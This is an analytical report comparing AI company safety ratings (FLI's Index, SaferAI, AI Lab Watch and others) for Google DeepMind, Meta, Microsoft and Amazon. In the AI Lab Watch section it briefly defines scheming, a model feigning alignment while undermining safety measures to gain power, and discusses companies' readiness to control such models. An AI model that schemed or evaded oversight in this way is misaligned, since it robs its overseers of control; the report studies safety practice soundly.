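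FLI does not mention Microsoft or Amazon when it explains its choices, so the reason for leaving them out has to be inferred. Their models presumably ranked too low on Arena, since FLI's other criteria didn't help them. Neither could get in as a regional representative, because the Index already had five American companies, and neither could benefit from the preference for returning companies, because they weren't in the previous edition. Nothing in FLI's account suggests that it looked at the two companies' safety practices before leaving them out.

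The previous edition also left out Microsoft and Amazon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), one of the grading sheets for the December 2025 edition, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Five are American and three are Chinese, so FLI can't have been guaranteeing a place to a European company then. All eight returned in July 2026, and Mistral was the only addition.

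Choosing companies by capability makes sense for an index that is largely about extreme risks, because a company with weaker models is less likely to build the first model that can help with a biological weapon or escape human control. The reviewers also have limited time, and the grading sheets for nine companies already run to about 85 pages.

Arena is only a rough guide to this kind of danger, though, because a model can write answers that people like without being especially good at hacking or biology. A public leaderboard also can't rank a model that a company has kept for its own staff.

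FLI's exceptions make it harder to defend leaving out Microsoft and Amazon. If FLI can include Mistral because of its location and DeepSeek because of its ambitions, it could also include two of the world's largest technology companies. It would have plenty to grade, because Microsoft and Amazon are both on METR's list of the twelve companies that have published a safety framework. FLI tells Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which it already grades, that they still need to publish a full one.

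FLI says it plans to cover more companies and regions. For now, the Index ranks each company only against the others FLI selected. Meta's fourth place out of nine might have been lower if FLI had included Microsoft and Amazon, since both did at least as well as Meta on the two scorecards described next.

### Checking companies against governments' lists

Besides SaferAI's framework ratings, only two scorecards cover all four companies. Each is based on what a government said it wanted from AI companies in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues used the British government's list to score the safety policies that six companies published for the UK's AI Safety Summit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration.

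| | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 practices recommended by the UK government | 8 commitments to the White House, split into 30 indicators |
| Evidence | Policies published on 27 October 2023 | Companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 76.7% (Google as a whole) |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 58% | 66.7% |
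| Meta | 48% | 66.7% |
| Highest score | 82% (Anthropic) | 83.3% (OpenAI) |

In the British exercise, a company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met, and none for each it failed, up to a maximum of 84. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored about 63 (a C), Amazon about 49 (an E), and Meta about 40 (an F). At least two people checked every score, and the group published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

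Google DeepMind and Microsoft lost most of their points on the same issue. The UK government wanted companies to explain how they would strengthen their safeguards as models became more capable, as safety frameworks now do. Google DeepMind was still writing its plan. Microsoft referred to one that OpenAI was still writing, so it was relying on another company for a central part of its policy. The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls "excellent" but wanted a stronger commitment to protecting model weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access.

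Amazon's short policy had a strong section on the physical security of its data centres, but it did not mention risk management, commit to outside audits, or consider sharing more information with governments. Amazon may have had good practices that the policy left out, so the E is better evidence of how little the company had disclosed than of what it was doing.

Meta did well on prioritising research into the risks of AI and badly on securing model weights and preventing misuse. The poor results were partly due to its decision to release the weights of its models. The UK government noted in its document that a developer who releases weights has less oversight of how people use the model and can't apply many of the recommended safeguards. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can monitor users, add safeguards later, or withdraw the model. Whether Meta deserved an F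 therefore depends a good deal on whether it was right to release the weights.

Some of the 42 practices did little to separate the companies. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought might be too vague. None met the practice on preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by quickly withdrawing a model.

The British scores are now largely out of date. The group described its work as a rapid review and has not repeated it. All four companies have since published the frameworks that were missing or incomplete in 2023, and Meta has kept the weights of its latest flagship model private.

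The American commitments were broader, and all four companies were among the first seven to sign them, in July 2023. They promised to let experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to watermark AI-made images and audio, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they kept these promises.

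Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the commitments. A company got a point if the researchers found that it had published evidence of doing what the indicator described. They didn't use journalism, leaks or outside analysis. This keeps the comparison fair, since every company can decide what to publish, but a missing point may only mean that a company published nothing on the subject. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting.

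Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases. The whole team settled the other 117, about seven per company, by discussion. Google and Microsoft are one indicator apart, and Google leads Meta and Amazon by only three, so these differences could easily depend on how a few of those discussions went.

The results on particular commitments are more revealing. All four companies missed the same four indicators:

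- sharing non-public information about risks with the government;
- testing for every risk named in the commitments;
- having a programme to detect threats from insiders;
- supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic met the first two. They had signed agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing. The researchers found no such agreement for Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, although these companies dealt with the government in other ways, such as selling it AI systems.

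Protecting model weights produced a wide gap. Microsoft met two of the three indicators, as many as any company, because it described a secure research environment and controls on access. Google and Amazon must have met one each, since they were neither among the top scorers nor among the eleven companies with zero. Meta met none. It was still releasing the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect. (Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the first figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

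Of the four, only Google got the point for empowering its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. It had built safety assessments into the process for launching models and authorised the team to block malicious users.

Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues gave it the point despite noting that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. This rule keeps the scoring consistent but makes the total a poor guide to how a company behaves on balance.

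The totals also cover a lot besides catastrophic risk. Seven of the 30 indicators concern watermarking or benefits to society, and another seven concern public reporting. All four companies got full marks for watermarking, which added more than 13 percentage points to each score. Microsoft's 73% is therefore good evidence that it had acted on many of its promises by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that it was ready for a dangerous model.

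A 2024 MIT Technology Review article by Melissa Heikkilä, which Wang and colleagues compare with their own results, provides some independent support for the overall picture. Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how they had kept their promises, and all four companies replied. She found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.

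### Preparing for catastrophic risks

Scores are far lower on AI Lab Watch, whose author, Zach Stein-Perlman, worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In July 2025, he gave Google DeepMind 21%, Meta 5% and Microsoft 3%. Anthropic got the highest of his seven scores, 27%. He did not score Amazon.

He divided the subject into seven categories and weighted each by how important it was for safety at the time and how much could be learned from the available evidence. The next table gives each company's score in each category, with the points that score added to the company's total in brackets.

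| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% (7.8) | 1% (0.3) | 1% (0.3) |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% (1.7) | 2% (0.4) | 2% (0.4) |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% (7.8) | 28% (3.9) | 15% (2.1) |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% (0.5) | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% (0.6) | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% (1.0) | 0% | 0% |
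| Planning | 6% | 26% (1.6) | 0% | 1% (0.1) |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% | 3% |

Safety research accounts for about three-quarters of Microsoft's score and 85% of Meta's. Without that category, Microsoft would have about 0.8 points and Meta about 0.7, so Meta's lead comes entirely from its research and its help for outside researchers.

Stein-Perlman gives companies credit for publishing this kind of research because it can make competitors' models safer too. But a company can publish good research without applying it to its own products. He found almost nothing at Meta or Microsoft in the categories on how a company handles its own models.

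Google DeepMind's score is more balanced, with research and risk assessment each contributing a little over a third. The company also had the highest planning score of the seven companies. In that category, Stein-Perlman asked whether a company was planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities would appear soon and that making models safe would be hard.

The low scores partly reflect his criteria. "Scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. He expected companies that couldn't reliably prevent this to be ready to catch some scheming models and to safely use models that might be scheming. No company scored more than 8%. For extreme security, he expected companies to be preparing to protect their models and code from even the most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Microsoft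 got 0% for this, although Wang and colleagues had ranked its published protections for model weights among the best.

A score of 3% means that a company had publicly done very little of what he thought AI companies should do, not that it was seven times worse than Google DeepMind in any measurable sense.

He wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". The weights and many of the scores were his own judgement calls, and he had no panel to average out his mistakes. Having a single judge has some advantages for readers who share his main worry, because he applied the same idea of what matters to every company. Readers who care more about fraud, bias or child safety will learn little from his scores.

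The scorecard is also out of date, since Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. Meta's 1% for risk assessment predates its detailed report on Muse Spark. Meta would almost certainly score higher now, though it's unclear how much higher.

FLI still uses his list of companies' safety research, adding newer papers and the companies he hadn't covered. Meta and Microsoft had earned most of their points from that list.

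### Disclosure and risk management

The third Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al., December 2025) scored Amazon, Google and Meta but not Microsoft. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model (34), the model itself and its release (30), and what happens once people use it (36).

About a quarter of the indicators deal directly with safety. Twenty cover training data, and nine cover computing power, including the energy and water used in training. A company could therefore publish excellent safety tests and still get a mediocre total score because it kept its data sources secret.

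Wan and colleagues put Google, Meta and Amazon in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 out of 100. Since 2024, Meta's score had fallen by 29 points to about 30, while Google had lost six points and Amazon two. Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 40, roughly the same as the average for all 13 companies. IBM came first with 95.

In the first edition, in 2023, Meta disclosed the most of the six companies that have appeared in every edition. By 2025 it disclosed the least. The researchers had rewritten the indicators by then, and harder questions may explain some of the fall. But Google and Amazon faced the same questions and their scores fell far less, so most of Meta's drop probably reflects what it disclosed.

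The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and had to gather the information themselves for six that didn't. Amazon, Google and Meta did submit reports, so Meta's fall also wasn't simply due to ignoring the request.

Amazon has improved since 2023, when it scored well below average and was in the bottom three of ten companies. It has caught up with companies that were then far ahead of it. Wan and colleagues also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, including Amazon, were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and Amazon was still far behind them.

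Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is plausible, though hard to test with five companies. If it is right, publishing more scores may lead the worst performers to catch up without getting Google or Amazon to improve much.

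This scorecard is the most likely of the group to produce new results, because its team has run it since 2023 and describes it as annual. For the latest edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed how well Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed high-priority risk-management practices for general-purpose AI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and the researchers called for stronger documentation and controls, especially in assessing risks and in managing models after release. The practices probably came from Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

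eWeek reports no scores, so its account doesn't show whether Google or Meta did better. The criticism of risk assessment fits the Index, in which neither company got more than a C+ for it three months later. Microsoft and Amazon were missing again.

### Microsoft and Amazon

No single scorecard gives a recent and broad view of Microsoft or Amazon. The table uses results from separate scorecards to show the closest evidence for each of the Index's six domains. None of this evidence is equivalent to a grade from FLI's panel.

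| Index domain | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1% (AI Lab Watch, 2025) | Missed the indicator for testing all the promised risks (Wang and colleagues, evidence to 2024) |
| Current Harms | Full marks for watermarking (Wang and colleagues) | Full marks for watermarking (Wang and colleagues) |
| Safety Frameworks | 18% (Stelling and colleagues) | 18% (Stelling and colleagues) |
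| Existential Safety | 15% for safety research, 2% for preventing scheming (AI Lab Watch) | Met the practice of conducting safety research (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2023) |
| Governance and Accountability | No point for empowering its trust and safety team (Wang and colleagues) | No point for empowering its trust and safety team (Wang and colleagues) |
| Information Sharing | No point for sharing information with the government (Wang and colleagues) | About average for disclosure (Wan and colleagues, 2025) |

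There is least evidence on the two domains that matter most for catastrophic risk. Stein-Perlman's 1% is the most direct score for how well Microsoft tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and it dates from July 2025. Amazon has no comparable score. It got credit for safety research in the British exercise, but so did all six companies, so the credit is little help in judging how much research Amazon does. Current Harms is hardly better covered. Watermarking is one of that domain's nine indicators, and no rater has compiled a record of the harms that Microsoft's or Amazon's AI products may have caused, as FLI did for Google and Meta.

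The missing grades for Microsoft and Amazon can't reliably be estimated from SaferAI's percentages. Stelling and colleagues put the frameworks of all four companies within three points of each other. But in December 2025, FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, although SaferAI had scored the two almost equally, so a score of 18% could correspond to either grade.

Security is a strength at both companies across the scorecards. Reviewers praised Microsoft's controls and Amazon's data centres in 2023, and Amazon later got SaferAI's highest score for protecting models from theft. Microsoft scored higher than Amazon in 2024 for its published protections for model weights, but Amazon's framework came out after that study's cut-off.

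Microsoft and Amazon have also addressed some of the criticisms from 2023. Microsoft now has its own framework and no longer has to point to OpenAI's. Amazon, which hadn't considered sharing more information with governments, now promises to tell government agencies and other developers about threats. The companies' commitments have improved, but the scorecards contain little evidence about whether either company has followed through.

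Some of this would be easy to find out. Microsoft and Amazon published safety policies when the UK government asked for them in 2023, and both answered MIT Technology Review's questions a year later. FLI could send its existing survey to both companies and publish their answers without grading them.

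## Why do the ratings rank the same company differently?

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index and on AI Lab Watch. Changes at the companies can't explain this, because the rankings already differed in July 2025. That month, Meta led 22% to 20% in SaferAI's ratings, but Google DeepMind led 1.76 to 1.06 in the Index and 21% to 5% on AI Lab Watch.

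The raters judge different things, weight them differently, and rely on different people's judgement. For these two companies, the choice of what to judge matters most.

Comparing the percentages themselves makes little sense. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and AI Lab Watch gave it 21%, but SaferAI's score puts it roughly level with Meta, while AI Lab Watch's is four times Meta's. One reader of Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked in the comments what a score of 50% or 100% would mean.

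### What the raters judge

SaferAI rates only what a company promises in its safety framework. The Index also covers tests, harms, research, governance and openness, so frameworks count for just a sixth of the overall score. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a number for every domain in the July 2025 edition, so we can measure how much this difference matters. We calculated the last column from those numbers.

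| Domain, July 2025 | Google DeepMind | Meta | Google DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Current Harms | 2.50 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Information Sharing | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The companies tied in the only domain devoted to the documents that SaferAI rates, so Google DeepMind's entire lead came from the other five domains. Almost half of that lead came from Information Sharing. Meta lost marks there because its leaders publicly played down extreme risks. It also hadn't reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Neither fact could affect a score based only on Meta's framework.

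A company can do well at risk modelling, which means explaining how a model could cause a disaster, and still report little about its tests of whether a real model could. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 69% for risk modelling and Google DeepMind 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025). But when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it said only that it had tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks, and gave no results. Google DeepMind described its hacking tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro in detail, published the results, and released a test suite for others to use.

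Risk assessment and safety research account for about 70% of Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch. SaferAI also rated Google DeepMind well ahead in October 2024. It still counted research papers and model cards then, but Meta also hadn't yet published a framework.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence looked only at written policies in 2023 and put Google DeepMind well ahead, so judging documents alone doesn't always favour Meta. But those policies covered a much wider range of subjects than today's frameworks. For example, the reviewers singled out a Google DeepMind rule that teams must apply to a dedicated data team before using data for research.

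Stelling and colleagues argue that their results complement the other ratings rather than contradict them, because each rating measures a different part of safety practice. This explains the differences in the overall scores well, but not why FLI's panel and SaferAI sometimes disagree about the frameworks themselves.

### How much each part counts

SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, which is a judgement like any other weighting. The next table shows how the overall scores would change if one dimension counted for 40% and the others for 20% each. SaferAI publishes only the equally weighted overall scores (rounded to whole numbers), and the other rows are new calculations from its dimension scores.

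| Weighting | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20.5% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Risk identification 40% | 20.8% | 21.6% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation 40% | 20.6% | 22.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| Risk treatment 40% | 21.8% | 21.0% | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Risk governance 40% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

Risk treatment is the only dimension in which Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta (27% to 20%). If it makes up more than about 32% of the overall score and the other dimensions share the rest equally, Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta overall. Because SaferAI rounds its dimension scores, the true threshold could be several points higher or lower.

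Microsoft ranks above Google DeepMind when governance counts for 40% of the overall score, because Microsoft scores 25% on governance and Google DeepMind scores 12%. Governance would have to count for about 42% for Microsoft to pass Meta as well.

A rater could fairly give risk treatment extra weight, because safeguards reduce the risk directly. One of FLI's reviewers in July 2025 stressed both treatment and governance, arguing that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". But a company can't choose good safeguards for a risk it hasn't identified or measured, which is a reason to weight the four dimensions equally.

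Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven of Stein-Perlman's categories and got a better grade in every domain of the last two editions of the Index. Different weights would therefore not put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in these other two ratings.

### Who does the judging

The Safety Frameworks domain of the Index shows most clearly how the judge affects a rating, because the domain's four indicators come from SaferAI but FLI's own panel gives the grades.

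| | Google DeepMind, SaferAI | Meta, SaferAI | Google DeepMind, FLI's panel | Meta, FLI's panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 20% | 22% | 1.50 (D+) | 1.50 (D+) |
| December 2025 | 20% | 21% | 2.45 (C+) | 1.62 (D+) |
| July 2026 | No comparable score | No comparable score | C | C- |

SaferAI's figures in the December row come from the 2026 revision of its ratings, which covers the frameworks the two companies had at that time.

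In July 2025, the two sets of results were close. FLI had given its panel SaferAI's assessment as evidence, and FLI attributed the remaining differences to the panel's weights. SaferAI's scores make this plausible. Google DeepMind scored 17% for risk identification and Meta scored 33%. The companion sheets, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025), give Google DeepMind 31% for risk analysis and 16% for governance, and Meta 36% and 15%. Since the totals were 20% for Google DeepMind and 22% for Meta, their scores for risk treatment must have been roughly 16% and 4%. If treatment and governance had each counted for 31% of the total, and the other two dimensions for 19% each, both companies would have scored about 19%. A panel that gave more weight to treatment and governance, as at least one reviewer did, could therefore have rated the two companies equally.

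The December results are much further apart. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave OpenAI 2.55, Google DeepMind 2.45 and Meta 1.62, which put Google DeepMind just behind OpenAI and far ahead of Meta. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind is one point behind Meta and 13 points behind OpenAI.

Different weights for the four dimensions can't explain this. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 7 points on risk treatment and trails OpenAI by 11. On the other three dimensions, it trails Meta by at most 6 points and OpenAI by at least 7. Any set of weights would therefore put Google DeepMind closer to Meta than to OpenAI. The panel must have judged the frameworks themselves differently from SaferAI, or cared about different details within each dimension.

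FLI's panel and SaferAI judged Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its safety framework differently. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels. FLI's panel welcomed the early-warning tests, which leave a margin before a model reaches a dangerous level, and the addition of manipulation and misalignment. SaferAI gave little weight to that wider coverage and took marks off for vaguer thresholds and weaker promises.

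The raters saw similar strengths and weaknesses in Meta's framework too. FLI's panel liked the framework's risk modelling and outcome-based thresholds, but thought it covered too few risks, required safeguards too late, and didn't specify who could halt development.

Some of Google DeepMind's rise may have had little to do with its new framework. Between the two editions, the panel's scores for Anthropic and OpenAI rose by 0.50 and 0.55, although Stelling and colleagues list no changes to either company's framework. Two new reviewers, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, had also joined the panel. But Meta gained only 0.12, so a general rise in grades probably doesn't explain all of Google DeepMind's 0.95 gain.

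SaferAI's one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind means little, so the more serious disagreement is over whether Google DeepMind's framework is nearly as good as OpenAI's. Readers can't fully resolve this disagreement because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

By July 2026, both companies had new frameworks, which SaferAI's scores here don't cover. If FLI rounds scores down, as it appears to, the gap between its panel's scores for the two companies had shrunk from 0.83 to less than 0.6.

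### Evidence the ratings share

The Index and AI Lab Watch both rate Google DeepMind well above Meta, but the credit they give Google DeepMind for research is based largely on the same papers. The Future of Life Institute builds on Stein-Perlman's list of safety research, so if his list leaves out important work by Meta, the Index will too unless the institute's staff notice the gap.

The Index depends on SaferAI in a similar way. FLI adopted SaferAI's assessment in July 2025, drew on its indicators that December, and used both its indicators and evidence in 2026. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, FLI's reviewers could easily miss it too. Stelling and colleagues also borrow from another rater, citing AI Lab Watch when they discuss whether xAI kept its promises.

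These shared inputs affect only a limited part of the Index: the Safety Frameworks domain and one of the four indicators in Existential Safety.

Leaving out both domains increases Google DeepMind's lead in the July 2025 scores from 0.70 to 0.95 points (calculated for this report from the table of domain scores). FLI therefore didn't simply take its ranking of the two companies from SaferAI or AI Lab Watch.

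FLI and SaferAI start from the same four headings and largely the same documents, but they disagreed in December 2025. Their disagreement suggests that experts can read the same framework and differ on whether broad coverage makes up for vague promises.

### Where the ratings agree

Anthropic ranks first in all three ratings, but even its scores are low. SaferAI scores OpenAI higher than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon on every dimension, so no change in weighting would lift any of the four above OpenAI. The four could easily change order among themselves without getting much closer to the top of SaferAI's table.

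FLI and SaferAI also agree that neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has made its thresholds measurable enough. In July 2026, FLI recommended that both companies make their thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered". Both raters also found too little independent oversight at the two companies. This overlap is unsurprising, since FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks.

The raters' agreement about loss of control is more persuasive because they reached it in different ways. Stein-Perlman wrote his own criteria for preventing scheming, and FLI's panel graded Existential Safety on indicators that don't come from SaferAI, but both gave Google DeepMind and Meta poor marks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped", and that frameworks typically describe open research questions where they should set out safeguards. Google DeepMind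 does better than Meta on both scorecards that grade loss of control separately, but none of the raters thinks either company is ready to control a highly capable model.

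## Do the grades measure how safe a company is?

The grades mostly measure how careful a company looks from the outside. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the Index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. SaferAI's ratings cover only what companies promise. No rater estimates how likely a company's models are to cause a disaster. That likelihood also depends on how capable the models are and how people use them, so a careless company with a weak model could be less dangerous than a careful company with a very powerful one.

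Critics have made this point about Anthropic, which ranks first in the Index. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts that rank with a reported link between the company's technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement against Anthropic that now has more than 1,000 signatories. The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says the company has cultivated an image of responsibility while racing toward superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments.

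The Future of Life Institute's panel would probably agree with some of this, since it gave Anthropic a D+ for Existential Safety. The criticism applies less to the grade than to anyone who takes first place to mean "safe". One of the panel's reviewers warned of "safety-washing" by companies whose products differ only marginally on the largest risks. Similarly, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is evidence of better practices, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's models are less dangerous.

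Yoshua Bengio defended the first Index on other grounds. He told TIME that such ratings are an essential step in holding companies to their safety commitments and can bring good practices to competitors' attention. A rating could do both without measuring safety precisely.

### Silence and broken promises

A company that is careful but publishes little will get low grades from raters who rely on what it publishes. Google DeepMind made a similar objection in July 2025, after falling behind Meta in SaferAI's ratings, saying that the report didn't take into account all of its safety efforts, according to Semafor. This was true, because SaferAI had deliberately stopped counting research papers and model cards.

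Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. They accept that a detailed promise can expose a company to legal liability, but argue that this is part of what makes a framework useful to outsiders. A low score therefore means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Their argument is a good reason to give companies that don't publish their practices a lower grade for accountability, but it doesn't show that those practices are poor.

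The results of FLI's survey fit the objection. In the 2026 edition, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of that exact split would be 1 in 126. Fortune reported that Meta was the only American company in the Index not to answer in December 2025. Meta answered in 2026 and its score rose, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell.

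The survey probably explains only part of this pattern. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Only 0.01 points separate fifth place from sixth, and Google DeepMind came third of seven in July 2025 without answering the survey.

When a company discloses nothing, reviewers have to decide how to interpret the missing information. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers reached different conclusions about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. The lack of reports could mean that employees can speak up safely or that nobody has looked for retaliation.

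Companies can also get credit for promises they don't keep. In 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. Critics said this appeared to violate several of its pledges, including its commitments to the White House, and British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Google did not appear to publish a longer safety report until late June. In July, FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind a B for Information Sharing, its best grade in that edition. That grade covered many other kinds of disclosure, so one late report may not have affected it much.

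Critics also said Meta's model card for Llama 4 was too brief. SaferAI's rating that July could not reflect either company's problem, because it scored the companies' frameworks and model cards don't affect that score.

Stelling and colleagues give the clearer example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4's results on hacking tests also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft of the framework, and the final version, published a month later, left those thresholds out. Yet in July 2025 xAI scored far higher than Google DeepMind and Meta for setting a risk tolerance, because it had written one down with numbers.

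This objection applies strongly to SaferAI's scores but only partly to the Index, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also looks at news reports, lawsuits and the treatment of employees. FLI concludes that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. But it still gave the four companies without a safety framework some credit in the Index for signing safety commitments.

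### Claims that outsiders can't check

The raters can't inspect a company's computers, read its internal test results or interview its staff under oath. The Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. To reduce this problem, it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. That makes the comparison more reliable but leaves out important practices that companies keep secret.

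The security of model weights is the most serious omission. If a thief copied the weights, most of the safeguards that the raters credit would stop working. FLI acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights. It says it looks instead at how they assess the hacking risks of their models, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's systems and still leave its own poorly defended.

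SaferAI scores companies on security based only on what they write. Amazon's 74% for protecting models from theft shows that it described its measures well, not whether they would stop a skilled attacker. Companies can also legitimately withhold some details, because a full account of their defences would help attackers.

An auditor could examine a company's defences confidentially and publish only a verdict. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company with strong practices and a thin framework from one with a detailed framework that it doesn't follow. Either company might deserve a different score from the one it received.

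In September 2026, Google, Meta and four other companies signed a White House accord. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The signatories voluntarily agreed to have an outside party assess their safety practices and report to a committee of each company's board, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The four commitments the newsletter lists don't include publishing the results, so the accord could make the companies safer without giving raters any better evidence.

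The objection is weaker for matters that outsiders can observe directly. Anyone can see whether Google has published a whistleblowing policy or a model card, and researchers can run a safety benchmark on any model they have access to. The grades are most trustworthy on these points. For security, internal monitoring and how executives make decisions, the raters mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

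### Whether a process exists and whether it works

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes the right processes, not whether those processes are well designed. A company could define clear thresholds and score well for them, but set them so high that a dangerous model would pass. It could promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence. SaferAI could not detect either problem without internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

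This concession is slightly too broad. SaferAI also grades companies on whether they justify their thresholds and whether they show that their safeguards are sufficient, and no company scored above 25% on the safeguards criterion. A company with an empty process would therefore find it hard to get a very high overall score. But it could still outscore its rivals only by describing the process in more detail, and the four companies' scores are so close that this could change their order.

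The link between a better framework and less risk is also an assumption. Stelling and colleagues write that a company could become substantially safer by adopting its competitors' best commitments, if the quality of frameworks is correlated with risk reduction. Neither they nor FLI test whether it is. Naming someone to be responsible for risks, or deciding in advance when to stop, very likely has some effect, but its size is unknown.

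FLI tries to avoid part of the problem by grading Risk Assessment on the tests a company has actually run. But experts disagree about how much can be learned from those tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it is very difficult to ensure that developers can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects evaluations to become less accurate as companies move from single models to groups of AI agents, because more things can vary.

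A good grade for Risk Assessment means that a company has used the available methods well. If those methods miss a dangerous capability, even the company with the best grade may miss it. One of FLI's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

### Would other graders agree?

A rating is reliable if a different group of equally qualified people would give roughly the same grades. Researchers usually check this by having people grade separately and calculating how often they agree. Readers can't do this for the Index because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual grades confidential, publishing only the averages, and has each reviewer grade only some of the domains. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their own judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

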